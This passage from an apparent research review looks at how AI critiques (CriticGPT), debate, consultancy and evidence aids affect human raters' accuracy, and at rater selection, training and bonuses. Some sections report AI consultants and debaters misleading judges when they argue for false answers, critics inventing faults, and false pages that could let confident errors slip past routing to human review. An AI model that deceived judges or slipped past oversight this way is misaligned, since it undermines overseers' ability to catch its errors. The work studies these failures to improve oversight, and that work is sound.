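The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided because the researchers had asked a model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though the model sometimes objected to wrong ones. But participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. A checker that tried to find mistakes would probably mislead people less often. Most of the over-reliance occurred when the answers were lists or summaries. For short answers, such as a place name, accuracy hardly depended on the aid.

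### Evidence that people actually open

The main counterexample is *Show me the evidence*, in which Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no significant increase in reliance on wrong AI verdicts when they added explanations. Each of their 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, along with an AI's verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and the rest saw no real explanation. Everyone could open two documents of evidence in the same window.

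Participants relied on the AI's wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. These differences were not statistically significant. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies the researchers cite, people followed links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Having the evidence one click away may therefore make people depend less on the AI's argument.

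But all three groups saw a verdict and a certainty score, the combination that caused over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study. Without a group that saw no verdict, the experiment can't show whether the AI made people less accurate than they would have been alone. It shows only that adding an explanation didn't make matters noticeably worse. Doubtful participants could also choose to do more research instead of deciding, an option that a rater who must choose between true and false doesn't have.

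Between 55% and 57% of people who saw explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who didn't see any. Explanations can save time, but they also lead people to skip some of the reading that would reveal the explanations' mistakes.

An AI's verdicts, given without sources, can fail to help raters even when the AI is good at identifying false statements. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. GPT-3.5 correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true, called four false and was unsure about 13.

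The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. The AI's fact-checks did not improve discernment. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 percentage points. When the AI was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points, so people apparently took "unsure" as a reason to believe it. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18.1 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

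The human fact-checks gave useful information about true headlines and the AI's mostly did not, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust a fact-check because an AI wrote it. The result is also only indirect evidence about raters, because the participants were ordinary readers who weren't asked to find a model's errors.

### When people and AI do better together

Routing may succeed because it changes who is better at the task. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. They measured differences in standard deviations, which makes results on different scales comparable.

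In most of the experiments, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. A developer who cared only about performance would therefore often have done better to use just the AI or just the people.

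The average includes cases where people alone did better than the AI, and in those the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right on 73% of hotel reviews and 73% of bird pictures. People were right on 55% of the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. On the bird pictures, people were right on 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognizing when to ignore the AI.

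This fits the DeepMind results. On the full set of sentences, the AI was more accurate than unaided raters, and aided raters did not surpass it. On the 280 uncertain sentences, raters were more accurate than the AI, and quotations further improved the accuracy of less practised raters. Sending the uncertain sentences to people and then aiding them therefore uses the aid where the pooled evidence suggests it is most likely to work. This agreement is only suggestive, because the pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and few can have involved a language model that searches the web.

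Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the pooled results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same studies and offers a possible reason. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. When people saw explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, by 0.30, although this estimate is uncertain.

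People may need to see an AI's explanations fail before they learn when to doubt them. If so, experiments that never reveal the right answers may cause some of the over-reliance they measure. Raters often don't learn the answers in ordinary work either, because nobody knows the right answer to most items. But none of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

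### What if the quoted pages are false?

Quotations can protect a rater from an AI's bad reasoning only if the quoted sources are reliable. Jain and colleagues trained their checker to look for reputable evidence and warned raters that a quoted page might be untrustworthy. But they did not plant false pages or report how many of the retrieved pages were wrong, so the study did not test whether the quoted sources were reliable.

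The sentences that the AI misjudged also don't test whether raters can recognize a bad source. The AI may have found good pages and drawn the wrong conclusion from them, in which case a rater who read the quotations could correct it. The researchers suggest that the evidence may have been useful, and even correct, when the verdict was wrong. Their result shows only that raters can do without the AI's conclusions.

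The other experiments relied on honest sources even more directly. Si and colleagues retrieved paragraphs only from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the gold labels. Irons and colleagues took passages from the same article that determined whether an answer was right. Warren and colleagues told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable and hid the names of the sources. Some participants then looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents that contained statistics, which are easy to include in a false page.

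On a contaminated item, an aid that selects quotations could make raters less accurate than no aid. It would show them the lines that best support the falsehood, when they might otherwise have relied on correct knowledge or found a better page. Mostly false search results have made people less accurate than no results. The aid would also make routing less useful, because routing relies on people and the AI making different mistakes, and their mistakes become more alike when they read the same pages.

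False pages can also make the routing fail, because the checker's confidence measures only how often its runs agree. If nearly every search for the date of a minor treaty leads to copies of one wrong page, 32 of 33 runs may give the same false verdict. The checker's confidence would then be 97%, and no person would see the item.

Even without planted pages, the AI was confident in many of its errors. The published figures imply that it misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and that it rated about 125 of these with more than 62% confidence. In the best version of routing, people misjudged only about 43 of the sentences sent to them. Raters therefore had no chance to correct roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors, and better aids would not have removed any of these.

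## Do AI critiques and debates help raters find errors?

Raters can't catch every error with quotations from web pages. A program may fail because of a flaw in its logic, and a rater may have all the relevant evidence but misread it. Researchers have therefore also tested critiques and debates. In a critique, a model lists the faults it finds in an answer, and the rater checks them. In a debate, two models defend opposite verdicts, and a person decides which verdict is right.

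AI critiques have helped paid raters find more errors in code, but the critics also make up some errors. Debates have helped most when the debaters could quote a text that settled the question and software confirmed the quotations. Debates that draw on the open web may help less, because both sides can find something to quote.

### How a critique works

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs. CriticGPT receives a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and explains what is wrong with each. In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a certain folder. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name, and CriticGPT points out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A rater with some programming experience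 can test this in a minute.

To train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, OpenAI needed answers with known errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on the rankings with RLHF. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

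For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code themselves. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and took about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's to the human one 63% of the time.

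Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented faults and trivial complaints. Contractors working alone invented the fewest faults. Those who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but less often added any, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

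This is unusually direct evidence about paid raters, and part of it could be checked against known bugs. But the code was short, and the inserted bugs differed from the mistakes a model makes on its own. The critic and the model it criticized are also old. A current critic would find more errors, but those that remain in a current model's output are probably harder to find.

### Thorough critics invent more faults

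A critique that lists more faults is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticized. A larger bonus produced longer critiques with more real faults and more invented ones. The researchers don't know what size of bonus would lead to the best ratings.

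The best setting depends on how well raters can check the critic's reports. In the following invented example, 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and raters approve every answer that the critic doesn't flag.

| Critic | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Rater accuracy if they believe every flag | Rater accuracy if they check every flag correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 120 | 80 | 84% | 92% |
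| Thorough | 180 | 400 | 58% | 98% |

A thorough critic is better if raters can recognize its false alarms, and far worse otherwise. Programmers can often check a reported bug by running the code. But if a critic objects to the date of a minor treaty, the rater has to search the web, and when misleading content about the treaty is common, the results may support a false objection.

CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which involved no programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

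The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which probably contained more errors to begin with, so the two figures don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. Some reviewers may also have accepted an invented fault, since these answers had no gold labels. The result still suggests that a critic can help a developer choose which finished ratings to check again.

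McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with the critic's help. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make a model trained on such ratings worse.

### How a debate works

A rater who reads one critique sees only one side of the argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models receive opposite answers to defend. Each presents its case and then responds to the other's over several rounds, after which a human judge chooses an answer. If training rewards the models for winning, and if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, telling the truth should be the best strategy.

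Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions one adviser who argues for a single answer. That answer is wrong half the time. The judge is in a similar position to a rater reading a persuasive answer that nobody challenges, but consultancy is harsher than ordinary rating because an ordinary AI model is usually wrong less than half the time and is rarely told to mislead.

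### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave debaters a large advantage in knowledge over judges by letting only them read the science fiction stories, each about 6,300 tokens long, that the questions were about. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be correct and decided whether to continue.

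The 19 participants, mostly students on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were shorter and showed them only 3.5% of the story on average.

Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and responded poorly to its opponent. It was also worse at deceiving the judge when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, succeeding 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

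In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with AI debaters, using stories from the same collection. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model found most persuasive. Software again marked the quotations that matched the story. The judges were 21 paid annotators, chosen from 30 for their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations.

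| Study | Debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates without questions, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A developer could send items below such a threshold to someone else.

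The mistakes in both studies suggest ways to improve debates. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In about a third, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the argument that had convinced them. A rater with a short deadline would be especially likely to stop too early.

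These experiments show that debate can transfer knowledge from someone who has read a text to someone who hasn't. They didn't test how well debate corrects false beliefs, because the stories were fictional and hardly any judge began with an opinion.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Raters often begin with an opinion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that judges may favour arguments that fit what they already believe, and may defer to a system because they assume it knows more than they do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19.

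The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed 121 claims that researchers had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block germs less effectively than surgical ones. They gave a verdict, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then gave a second verdict. Each session took about 11 minutes.

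| Judges and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's summary lists improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. About half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The difference among sceptics is reported as not statistically significant in the main text but as significant in a figure caption.

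The consultancy results show that a single wrong adviser can mislead many judges. The published figures imply that judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the falsehood. In the second case, more than half of the judges who had initially been right switched to the wrong answer.

Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs than at correcting mistakes judges were confident about. Among judges who started out at least 70% confident, 13% of those who were right changed to the wrong answer, and a third of those who were wrong changed to the right one. Among judges who started out at most 40% confident, 12% of those who were right changed to the wrong answer, and 62% of those who were wrong changed to the right one.

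On a contaminated item, most raters start with the wrong answer. Suppose that 35% are right at first, as in the invented set of 1,000 comparisons, and that they change their minds at the same rates as these judges. Debate would then raise accuracy to about 71% if the raters were unsure, but only to about 52% if they were confident. Even 52% would be a large improvement, but the labels would still be little better than chance.

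The comparison with consultancy was unfair because all 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. These differences matter less for the 7-point gain, which compares the same people before and after, but less careful judges might have gained less.

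### A 2026 experiment with a stronger model

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by giving each participant only one session. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debates and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancies.

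The gain from debate was statistically significant but may be partly due to the low starting point, since judges who changed their answers at random would also have moved from 41% towards 50%. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, because the percentages imply a group of only about 90 people. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

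Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped the verdicts and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy further. Voting can amplify a shared mistake, so the increase after debate suggests that debate moved enough people towards the correct answer for voting to favour it.

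AI judges benefited less reliably than human judges. When not instructed to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Developers therefore can't assume the benefit will remain if they replace human judges with a cheaper model.

### Why some debates help and others don't

Seeing one AI argument for each verdict did not help Jain and colleagues' raters. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading questions, even though the questions came from the collection that Michael and colleagues later used.

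The number of turns is probably not the main explanation, although a single turn gives neither side a chance to expose the other's mistakes. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with AI judges, accuracy was highest after one or two.

Access to evidence seems to matter more. Khan and colleagues' debaters had read the story and the judges had not, so each genuine quotation gave the judge new information. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web themselves, so the debaters had less to add. Similarly, according to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

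In another test with AI judges, Khan and colleagues let debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily in its own words. This fits Jain and colleagues' results with human raters.

Carro and colleagues' debaters had no tool for verifying quotations, yet human judges still became more accurate, so debate may sometimes help without verification. Their final accuracy was far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' judges reached, but the tasks differ too much to show how much of that gap verification explains.

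### Is the truth easier to defend?

Debate relies on the assumption that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Khan and colleagues found support for this when they had 20 AI debaters argue against one another. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. But in consultancy, where an AI argues without an opponent, more persuasive consultants lowered the judges' accuracy, much as Wen and colleagues' trained models misled people when unopposed.

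Part of the advantage may come from the models' training rather than from the truth. Developers had trained these models to be honest, and debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may not work as well with deceptive models. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants lied far more successfully than GPT-4, which suggests that this concern is real.

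The advantage also depends on having a text that both sides must accept. A debater can't quote a sentence that isn't in the story. Without verified evidence, Khan and colleagues write, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Web pages offer only partial protection, because software can confirm that a page contains a sentence but not that the sentence is true.

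A simple model shows what happens when false sources become common. Suppose that the debater defending the truth finds a convincing quotation with probability t, and the debater defending the falsehood finds one with probability f, independently. The judge believes whichever side has a quotation, and guesses if both or neither do. The judge is then right with this probability:

accuracy = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = ½ + (t − f)/2

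Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. If the honest debater can also discredit half of the false quotations, f falls by half. The values in the table are invented.

| Where the quotations come from | t | f | Accuracy | Accuracy if half of false quotations are discredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story both debaters have read | 0.9 | 0.2 | 85% | 90% |
| The web, well-covered topic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 65% | 80% |
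| The web, contaminated item | 0.4 | 0.9 | 25% | 47.5% |

On the contaminated item, the judge would do better than guessing only if the honest debater discredited more than 56% of the false quotations. The model favors debate because it leaves out the other debater's attempts to discredit genuine sources.

Discrediting a false source may also be harder than producing one, since checking a misleading article takes far more work than writing it. If an honest debater finds no record of an invented economist, the opponent can reply that the search was incomplete. On the other hand, a debater has a reason to point out that an opponent's three web pages copied the same source, which a hurried rater might miss.

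Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing debate with false sources. They gave the debaters real web sources, with reliable ones supporting the true version of each claim and misinformation supporting the false one. Judges could not open the sources and had to rely on what the debaters wrote about them. Accuracy still rose by 7 points, so debate can help even when some sources are false.

But the researchers found reliable sources easily, while they often had to search untrustworthy sites or lower-ranked results for the misinformation. Scientists had studied COVID-19 intensively, so the honest debater had plenty to cite, as with the well-covered topic in the table. The experiment did not vary the share of false sources, so it can't show what share would lead debate to favour the falsehood.

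*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two models work together instead of trying to persuade the judge. They reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. For the treaty, this might be a single question about what the signed document says. That would spare a rater much of the arguing, as long as the document is available and the rater can recognize the genuine copy.

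## Can selection, training and pay make raters more accurate?

Because a person still gives the final verdict when AI aids, critiques or debates are used, a developer can also try to improve that person's judgement by choosing raters more carefully, training them or paying them for accuracy. There is little evidence from rating work on any of these methods, and much of the other evidence comes from studies of the public judging news. That evidence supports paying for correct answers. Several kinds of training may make people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

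### Specialists and general raters

A pharmacist will presumably judge an answer about drug doses better than someone without medical training, but few studies seem to have directly compared specialists with general raters on the facts in AI answers. This is partly because specialists usually supply the gold labels, the judgments treated as correct when raters are scored. In Google DeepMind's study, trained fact-checkers supplied these labels, so there was no outside standard for scoring the fact-checkers.

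*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowdworkers and AI models with the human coders who labelled texts for 14 research papers. Agreement with the coders averaged 0.199 for crowdworkers and 0.329 for AI models on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 papers. These texts were not AI answers, and the coders' labels were not necessarily right, so the result is only a weak reason to doubt general raters. Still, it suggests that a developer should compare general raters with a cheap AI model before hiring them.

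Experts also disagree. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts labelled two sets of health facts, with 129 and 119 items. A small AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with individual experts about as well as they agreed with one another. One expert's label is therefore an unreliable reference answer, even on a factual subject.

Knowing a subject is also different from being good at checking claims about it. The experienced programmers who reviewed code for OpenAI still missed many inserted bugs. In a 2019 study, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and trusted its appearance, while the fact-checkers quickly left the site to find out who was behind it. For questions that raters answer by searching,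 a developer may get more accurate ratings by hiring people who check sources for a living than by hiring people with doctorates.

### What a qualifying test selects for

Developers can also test applicants directly. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 people took a paid trial in marking errors in AI-written text, and the researchers invited those with an F1 score above 0.5 to do the main task. F1 combines the share of real errors a person finds with the share of their marks that are correct. The bar was fairly low, since someone who finds half of the errors and whose marks are wrong half the time scores 0.5. About 50 people qualified and 45 took the job. The people who failed did not do the main task, so the study can't show how much the test improved the ratings.

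Suppose that half of the applicants are right on 80% of ordinary items and the other half on 60%. A 20-question test with a pass mark of 15 would admit 80% of the better applicants and 13% of the weaker ones. Those admitted would average 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for all applicants.

The same test might not improve accuracy at all on contaminated items. If both groups trust the same false page and are right 35% of the time, those who pass will also be right 35% of the time. To select raters who resist misleading content, the test has to include questions on which the top search results or common beliefs are wrong.

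Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a much larger benefit from screening. Participants took a 20-question test of rational thinking and then judged GPT-4's answers to similar questions. High scorers disagreed with the gold labels on 8% of answers, and low scorers on 34%. When they judged the same answers twice, high scorers gave the same verdict 92% of the time and low scorers 45%.

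The study had only ten participants, and the paper doesn't state how many were in each group. A single doctoral student wrote all the gold labels. The paper also describes the groups inconsistently, at one point calling them legal experts and the general population. The 45% figure is odd, because someone who chose between "right" and "wrong" by tossing a coin would repeat about half of their verdicts. At most, the study suggests that a test predicts performance on work that closely resembles the test.

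### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A training course can reduce the number of false answers that raters accept without improving their judgement. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* distinguishes truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false, from the acceptance threshold, which is how convincing a claim must be before a person accepts it. Researchers estimate both from the share of true items a person accepts (t) and the share of false items they accept (f):

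discernment: d′ = z(t) − z(f)

suspicion: c = −½ [z(t) + z(f)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The next table starts with a rater who accepts 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones, and shows the effect of raising either c or d′ by 0.3.

| Rater | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Accuracy if 90% of answers are true | Accuracy if 50% are true |
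|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 78% | 70% |
| More suspicious | 71% | 29% | 71% | 71% |
| Better at discerning | 84% | 34% | 82% | 75% |

The suspicious rater accepts the fewest false answers but, when most answers are true, is less accurate than before training. A developer who measured only the false positive rate would therefore choose the wrong training course.

Extra suspicion is especially harmful if people are already too doubtful. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People generally rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they were 0.32 standard deviations better at recognizing false items than true ones.

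### Lateral reading, inoculation and accuracy prompts

Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers left a site to see who was behind it, a practice called lateral reading. Wineburg and other colleagues later tested six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading in a study of 499 high-school students. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging websites than students in comparable classes.

In 2022 Folco Panizza and colleagues tested a much shorter version, a pop-up with advice on lateral reading, in two online experiments with 5,387 people. The pop-up made people more accurate when they didn't know the source of a scientific claim. Some claims were valid and others invalid, so it's less likely that people improved simply by distrusting everything. People saw the advice while doing the task, so the experiments don't show how long its effect lasts, and neither study tested paid raters.

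Inoculation gives people practice with manipulation techniques in the hope of helping them recognize the techniques later. In the browser game *Bad News*, for example, the player spreads fake news. *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) tested short videos about five techniques: emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks.

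Researchers disagree about whether inoculation helps people tell true from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos made people better at this without making them more suspicious. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools 30 experiments on several kinds of training, instead finds that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call items false, but no better at telling true from false.

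Neither analysis is conclusive. Two of Simchon's co-authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, helped develop such interventions. The analysis of 30 experiments could easily have missed a small benefit, because only 729 of the 19,260 people in its main comparison had received inoculation, according to its supplement.

Results for the game *Bad News* suggest that any benefit is modest. *Re-examining the bad news game* found no improvement in discernment in India. In one earlier experiment it lists, discernment among about 14,000 players rose by 0.17 standard deviations and suspicion by 0.40. That experiment had no control group, so practice with the headlines may have caused some of the change.

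It is also unclear how long the effects last. According to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, people who watched a video and later received a memory booster kept the full effect for 30 days. Boosters did not significantly help people who had read a text or played a game instead. The analysis of 30 experiments reports better discernment after three to four weeks, but its supplement suggests that training was not the cause. After four weeks, d′ appears to have risen by 0.18 in the control groups, and the change among inoculated people was 0.22 lower than in the control groups.

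Inoculation may also suit rating work poorly. It teaches people to spot manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language, but an AI answer that gives the wrong year for a treaty contains neither. Even when an answer uses these techniques, people may not notice them unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out that inoculation helps people identify techniques when a test asks about them, but they found only limited effects in a simulated feed (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

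An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true, for instance by asking them to rate one headline before they see others. In 2022 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 people and found that prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10% relative to a control group. What people intend to share may differ from what they believe, however, and in the analysis of 30 experiments, prompts changed neither discernment nor suspicion. Raters who are asked to judge accuracy have less need of a reminder, but one might help raters who are asked only for an overall preference.

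### What a training session for raters could contain

A training session based on this evidence would spend most of its time on lateral reading, using real rating tasks. For example, a trainee might receive an answer that dates a treaty to 1987, along with three web pages that support the date. They would look up who runs each site, trace where each page got the date, and discover that two pages had copied the third. Then they would look for the treaty itself.

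The part of the training based on inoculation would replace scapegoating and personal attacks with faults that occur in AI answers. Trainees could make one sentence of a correct answer false, or attribute an invented quotation to an economist at a real central bank. They would then look for similar faults in other people's work.

Half of the practice answers should be true, and trainees should learn the right verdict after each one. Their results should count true answers rejected and false answers accepted separately, so that trainees can see whether they have only become more suspicious. Feedback is sensible but unproven, because only 57 people in the analysis of 30 experiments received it on its own. Participants in Google DeepMind's study improved with practice, which suggests that experience with the task helps, but the study did not test a training course.

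A developer could test whether the session works by giving it to a random half of its raters, comparing the two groups, and repeating the comparison a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 40% to 34%, it would need roughly 1,000 judgements of false answers from each group if the judgements were independent. It would need somewhat more in practice, because each rater would supply several.

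### Paying for agreement teaches conformity

A developer without gold labels might pay raters a bonus for agreeing with each other. This rewards accuracy on ordinary items, because most raters get them right. But on a contaminated item, where 65% of raters choose the false answer, a rater who knows the truth has a 35% chance of earning the bonus by answering honestly and a 65% chance by giving the false answer.

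If every rater who knew the truth instead gave the answer most likely to earn a bonus, accuracy would fall from 35% to zero. The chance that two raters agree would rise from 54.5% to 100%, so the developer would pay more bonuses even though the labels were less accurate.

In 2023, Steve Rathje and colleagues also found that members of the American public judged political headlines more accurately when paid for correct verdicts, but less accurately when paid to identify headlines that their political allies would like.

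The wider evidence also supports paying for correct answers. In the analysis of 30 experiments, financial incentives were the only intervention that improved discernment without making people more suspicious. Panizza and colleagues found that payment made people more accurate, and that combining it with advice on lateral reading worked better than either alone. Among Google DeepMind's raters, a bonus for accuracy helped those without an aid on the sentences the AI had misjudged.

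### Bonuses for hidden gold items

A developer can pay raters for correct answers only if it knows some of those answers itself. It can mix items whose correct answers it knows (gold labels) into the ordinary work, unmarked, and base a bonus on raters' accuracy on those items. Because raters can't tell which items count, they have to take care with all of them to earn the bonus.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden test items should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They suggest using a few dozen to a hundred, because raters can learn to spot a smaller set. As candidates, they take the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain, which experts can then check. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with human preferences in more than 90% of the tenth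 of comparisons it was most certain about.

An experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared hidden items with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Mistakes on the hidden items were a better sign that a person's other ratings were poor than mistakes on the obvious checks. This supports using hidden items to identify careful raters, but the experiment did not compare accuracy with and without a bonus.

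Choosing items by a reward model's certainty has a weakness when misleading content is common. The model is most certain where its training labels agreed, so this method favours items that raters already find easy. It will tend to leave out items affected by misleading content or, if nearly all raters believed the false answer, include them with that answer as the gold label. A bonus based on such items rewards attention but gives raters no reason to question a popular falsehood.

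### How much checking does a bonus need?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse mathematically how a company should monitor and pay raters whose effort it can't see. They model effort as the share η of comparisons that a rater judges carefully instead of answering at random, much as Cai and Li model attentiveness.

The company can have an expert judge some of the same comparisons, or give the rater some comparisons twice and see whether the verdicts match. In both cases:

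chance of a match = (1 + kη) / 2

The number k measures how strongly a match indicates effort. When an expert checks one comparison, k = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the chances that a careful rater and the expert choose answer A. For repeated comparisons, k is 1 − δ, where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds.

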